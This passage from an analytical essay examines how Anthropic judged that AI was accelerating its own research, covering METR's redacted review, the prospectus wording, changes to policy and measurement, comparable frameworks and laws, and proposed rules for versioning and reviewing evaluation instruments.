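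The trend also depends on the choice of index. On Epoch AI's own version, the best score among all developers' models has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why the two versions differ. His best guess was that Anthropic's version includes more coding tasks and more tasks that require independent action, while Epoch's is influenced more by progress in mathematics. If so, both could be accurate measures of different abilities. The two trends also cover different models, and Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, as METR acknowledges. Scoring Anthropic's models on both indices over the same dates would show how much of the difference comes from the tests.

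### From "not reached" to "met"

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra based this on METR's public report and the wording of the policy. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that he shared many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that disclosing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster.

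Anthropic answered on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus and found that on 2 November Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The card is compatible with the amended prospectus because it concerns one model, while the prospectus statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

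The verdict changed because Anthropic switched from judging the acceleration it had measured to judging the acceleration it expected, not because the index reading was higher. METR's figures, 1.97 for the models in the August report and 1.9 for October, show no sign of a rise, though they come from different calculations.

Its policy allows either, and there is a good case for using forecasts. Benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, so a developer that waits for a clear trend may act too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

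But a threshold based on expectations is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. Outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts rose between August and November or Anthropic gave existing forecasts more weight. Publishing a dated forecast before each assessment, even as a range, would let them distinguish these explanations and later compare the forecast with what happened.

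### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic has fairly strict rules for changing the text of its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. Readers can therefore see that the company issued five versions between February and July 2026 and reworded the acceleration threshold in two of them.

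The July rewording dealt with a case in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays the same or slows. For example, if progress without AI has fallen to half its old rate because ideas are harder to find, and AI doubles it, then progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than in the past. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

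That reason fits the stated purpose of detecting when AI starts to rapidly improve itself. The timing was still awkward, because the new wording took effect a week before the date covered by the August risk report. The change probably made little difference to the verdict, since Anthropic's overall pace was rising and the excluded case did not apply. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by judging the same models under both the old and new wording.

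Changes to the measure face far fewer rules. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using evaluations specified in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The current policy requires each risk report to cover changes in safeguards, certain decisions to use models internally, and changes to the company's safety goals, but not changes in measurement methods. Anthropic can therefore move from a staff survey to an index, or add unreleased models to the index, without assigning a version number or giving a reason.

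Outside review could fill this gap, but the policy requires it only when a report covers models beyond the acceleration threshold and has significant redactions. The measure used to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore also helps determine whether outsiders must check that measure. This did no harm here, because Anthropic invited METR in before declaring the threshold met and the Trust can request a review at any time. A developer less willing to invite criticism could avoid both the threshold and the required review by using a lenient measure.

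### Other frameworks and laws

Other developers' rules also deal more with changes to documents than with changes to tests. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set thresholds for some automated tests in advance and left the final judgement on capabilities to people. It also reserved the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as it said so publicly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below the level of real concern, which leaves room for measurement error. If a test is replaced, its alert threshold has to be reset to keep that safety margin the same size.

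The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to record how and why they updated their safety framework, with a version number and a date. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify a material change to their framework within 30 days. But a developer that replaces its scaffold or judge may not have to change its framework, even though the replacement can change a score more than a revised framework does.

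An audit can catch a change in a metric only if the auditor examines the measurements. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover substantive outcomes. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its changelog on time and still miss that a new measure gives results 6 points lower than the old one.

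### Rules for changing an instrument

A developer can close most of these gaps by treating the instrument as it treats the policy. Besides naming the defect, announcing the change before seeing its effect and publishing old results beside new ones, it needs three rules:

- **Version numbers.** Every published result names the version of the tasks, scaffold, scorer and analysis behind it, as well as the set of models.
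- **A translated threshold.** The developer publishes the threshold on the new scale, along with its margin.
- **Outside review.** Someone who does not depend on the release checks the translation, with access to the data behind it.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that the last rule can work even for very sensitive data, though within limits. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public August report understated the acceleration overall, but redactions limited how it could share more detailed estimates. METR takes no payment for such work, although developers give it access to their models. If a reviewer can't publish the numbers, it should at least be free to state whether a change of method affected the verdict.

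### Flexibility and the temptation to adjust

Developers have good reasons to want freedom to change their tests. Anthropic's early policy prescribed a sixfold safety buffer and a fixed share of computing power for elicitation. It replaced these with general requirements in 2024 because specific methods could become outdated. It also found that testing every three months pushed its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over better ones. Thresholds can also be wrong. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. Keeping that trigger would have used effort on a lesser danger.

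A developer with a sound reason and one that wants to avoid a costly duty can make exactly the same change. Developers can also face pressure towards either a higher or a lower estimate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as basing the company's business plan on AI that speeds up its own research. Investors may welcome a high estimate of acceleration, while the security work required at the threshold gives the company a reason to prefer a low one.

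Revising a policy can also damage trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A critic in the post's LessWrong discussion replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as an explicit commitment. Both can be true, so a right to revise needs a procedure that people know beforehand.

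The procedure could let a change take effect immediately if it makes the required response more likely, since the main risk is an unnecessary precaution. A change that makes the response less likely could wait until the developer has published both results and an outsider has checked them. In the hacking example, the laboratory could lower its threshold to 41 on the day it adopts the new method, but would need the completed comparison before raising it to 44. If the old test has leaked or no longer runs, the cautious value would stay in force until there is better evidence.

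This rule would sometimes delay a justified correction. A scorer that wrongly counts failures as successful attacks could hold back a harmless model for weeks. The developer can shorten the delay by having an outsider regrade the stored transcripts. Anthropic's acceleration threshold leads to a programme of security, monitoring and reporting rather than an automatic pause, so the downside of acting a few months early is also much smaller than it would have been under the old policy.
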